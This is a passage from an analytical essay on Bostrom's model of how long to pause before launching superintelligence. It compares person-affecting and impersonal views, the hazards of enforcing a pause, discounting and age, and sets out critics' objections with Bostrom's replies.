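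Both pauses shorten by about eleven months, which is a tenth of one pause and a fortieth of the other. In the person-affecting model, present people lose 2.6 percent of their life expectancy, while in the impersonal model the probability of success falls by only 0.4 percent. The person-affecting loss is therefore nearly seven times as large after conversion, whereas the impersonal loss was three times as large when both models had the same hazard.

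That reversal depends on how often such a war would destroy the long-term future. The losses are equal if about 7 percent of these wars do. At 20 percent, the rate used in an earlier example, the impersonal loss is larger, and the best pause on the impersonal view is 28 years. Historians and climate scientists who disagree about whether civilisation would recover from a nuclear war may therefore reach very different conclusions about a pause on the impersonal view, but not on the person-affecting view.

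The conversion matters even more for a shock. If enforcement were certain to start this war on the first day, the shock to the long-term future would be 1 percent, far below the 47 percent that would rule out a pause. An impersonal planner who counted only survival would still pause, even though 30 percent of humanity would die. For present people, the shock would be 30 percent, above their limit of 22 percent, so they should prefer to launch at once. Few governments would accept the impersonal planner's choice, which is a reason to include deaths in the calculation, whatever weight one gives to future generations.

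Other disasters, such as a stable world dictatorship, could ruin the long-term future while killing few people. Their full probability belongs in the existential hazard, but hardly any of it in the death rate. To count the harm to present people, an analyst would need to lower the quality of life the model assigns them, which Bostrom allows for with a separate weight on life before the launch.

### If the pause never ends

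A permanent pause counts as a failure on the impersonal view, but people alive today would keep their ordinary lifespans. In Bostrom's basic model, this is only slightly better for them than a fatal war, because the 40 years of life they would keep are few compared with the 1,400 they could expect if superintelligence goes well.

If only present people count, a 1 percent yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent shortens the best pause from 9.5 years to 6.9. The same chance of a war that killed everyone would shorten it to 6.8. On the impersonal view, which counts the whole future, either danger shortens the best pause from 39 years to 16.

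The two dangers are not equally bad if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a remaining life of 1,400 years is worth 32.6 discounted years and an ordinary one 18.2. A permanent pause then preserves more than half the value of a safe launch. It is also better than launching today at a 50 percent risk, which is worth 16.3 years, so the fear of a permanent ban gives present people no reason to take that risk. Never launching is also the best option in Bostrom's discounted table in the extreme case where the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research makes no progress.

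This result assumes that life after the launch would be longer but no better. If life were also twice as good, launching today would be worth 32.6 discounted years, and a pause with more than a 31 percent chance of becoming permanent would be worse than launching today. A person's view of a permanent ban therefore depends less on whether they count future generations than on how much they expect superintelligence to improve their own life.

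### Discounting, age and mixed views

Discounting can favour either a longer or a shorter wait. It makes the centuries after a safe launch less valuable compared with the decades that a failed launch would take away, which favours caution. But it also makes people impatient for a better life. Bostrom's tables show both effects when the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year:

- With no discounting, the best wait is 9.4 years.
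- With a 3 percent discount rate, it is 11.3 years.
- If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is 6.7 years.
- If additional years of good life also have diminishing value, it is 8.4 years.

In the impersonal model, if the planner counts only the value of the future after launch, a discount rate acts like an addition to the background hazard, because each year of delay makes that future worth less. A rate of 1 percent a year shortens the best pause from 39 years to 16. An annual enforcement hazard of 0.5 percent then shortens it by 3 more years, compared with 17 years without discounting. Anyone who discounts the long-term future even slightly will therefore reach conclusions closer to the person-affecting ones.

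The best pause also differs among present people. For someone with 60 years left on average (a death rate of 1 in 60 per year), it is 13 years. For someone with 10 years left, it is less than a month, and an enforcement hazard of 0.5 percent reduces it to zero. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date for everyone together moves earlier.

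Many people care about both the living and the unborn. One commenter on Bostrom's paper reran his model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent, falling by 10 percent a year, the launch moved from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years. Every launch date in the basic table moved back by at least 4 years. Life expectancy changes slowly near its maximum, so a fairly small sacrifice by present people allows a much longer wait.

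Another way to combine the two views is to average the probability of success with life expectancy, expressed as a share of 1,400 years. With equal weights and an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause is about 17 years. A 0.5 percent annual risk of killing everyone would shorten it to 13 years, and the war in the previous example would shorten it to about 16. The weights are arbitrary, but with this method an analyst has to count each disaster twice, once for the deaths it causes and once for its threat to the future.

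### Objections to counting only present people

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that a count of healthy life-years leaves out other things existing people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end and, in some cases, to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for family works in both directions, since people have parents as well as children. He accepts that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis. He would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision.

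This reply is a fair defence of studying one view at a time. It also means that nobody should use Bostrom's dates as policy advice before considering the other views. Kulveit expects people to quote the paper as vague support for acceleration anyway, and Bostrom concedes that this is plausible.

A more hostile commenter compares the framework to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone to stay alive. The commenter argues that earlier generations who followed it would have risked human extinction for any faint hope of immortality. Bostrom answers that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on services for the living than on storing nuclear waste safely or preventing climate change. The commenter agrees that people care less about future generations, but points out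 that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The commenter is right about this, and even a modest concern for the future changes the dates considerably, as the 10 percent sacrifice shows.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the launch risk could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. His simplest comparison is between launching now and never launching, and there an immediate launch raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. By the same arithmetic, killing 97 percent of people for certain would be worthwhile if the remaining 3 percent lived for 1,400 years. The commenter who noticed this thinks almost everyone would find it abhorrent, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild.

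Bostrom replies that the simple comparison shows only the effect on life expectancy and doesn't make a 97 percent risk acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Both distinctions matter for enforcement, but his formula ignores them. It treats a 30 percent chance that everyone dies in a war the same as a war that is certain to kill 30 percent of people, whether the people who impose the pause start the war or merely fail to prevent it.

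The same commenter suspects that the model would postpone the launch forever, because the people alive next year will also have about 40 years left and the best choice might again be to wait. But a year of research lowers the launch risk from 50 to 45 percent, and the best wait is then 8.5 years, so the launch date doesn't change. The launch would be postponed forever only if research stalled while each new group of planners still expected it to succeed. Each group would then calculate that a 9.5-year wait was best.

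Several commenters doubt the life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom says he chose the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk. One critic asks why everyone would share in the benefits. If only a tenth of people received the longer life and the rest kept their ordinary 40 years, the best pause in the example would lengthen from 9.5 to about 12 years. If only a few thousand billionaires received it, a launch with any substantial risk would shorten the average life.

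Critics also complain that the paper never estimates the chance of extending life by other means, such as anti-ageing medicine or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would justify a longer wait. He thinks the social obstacles to freezing are formidable and that research on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause as late as possible, when such AI already exists.
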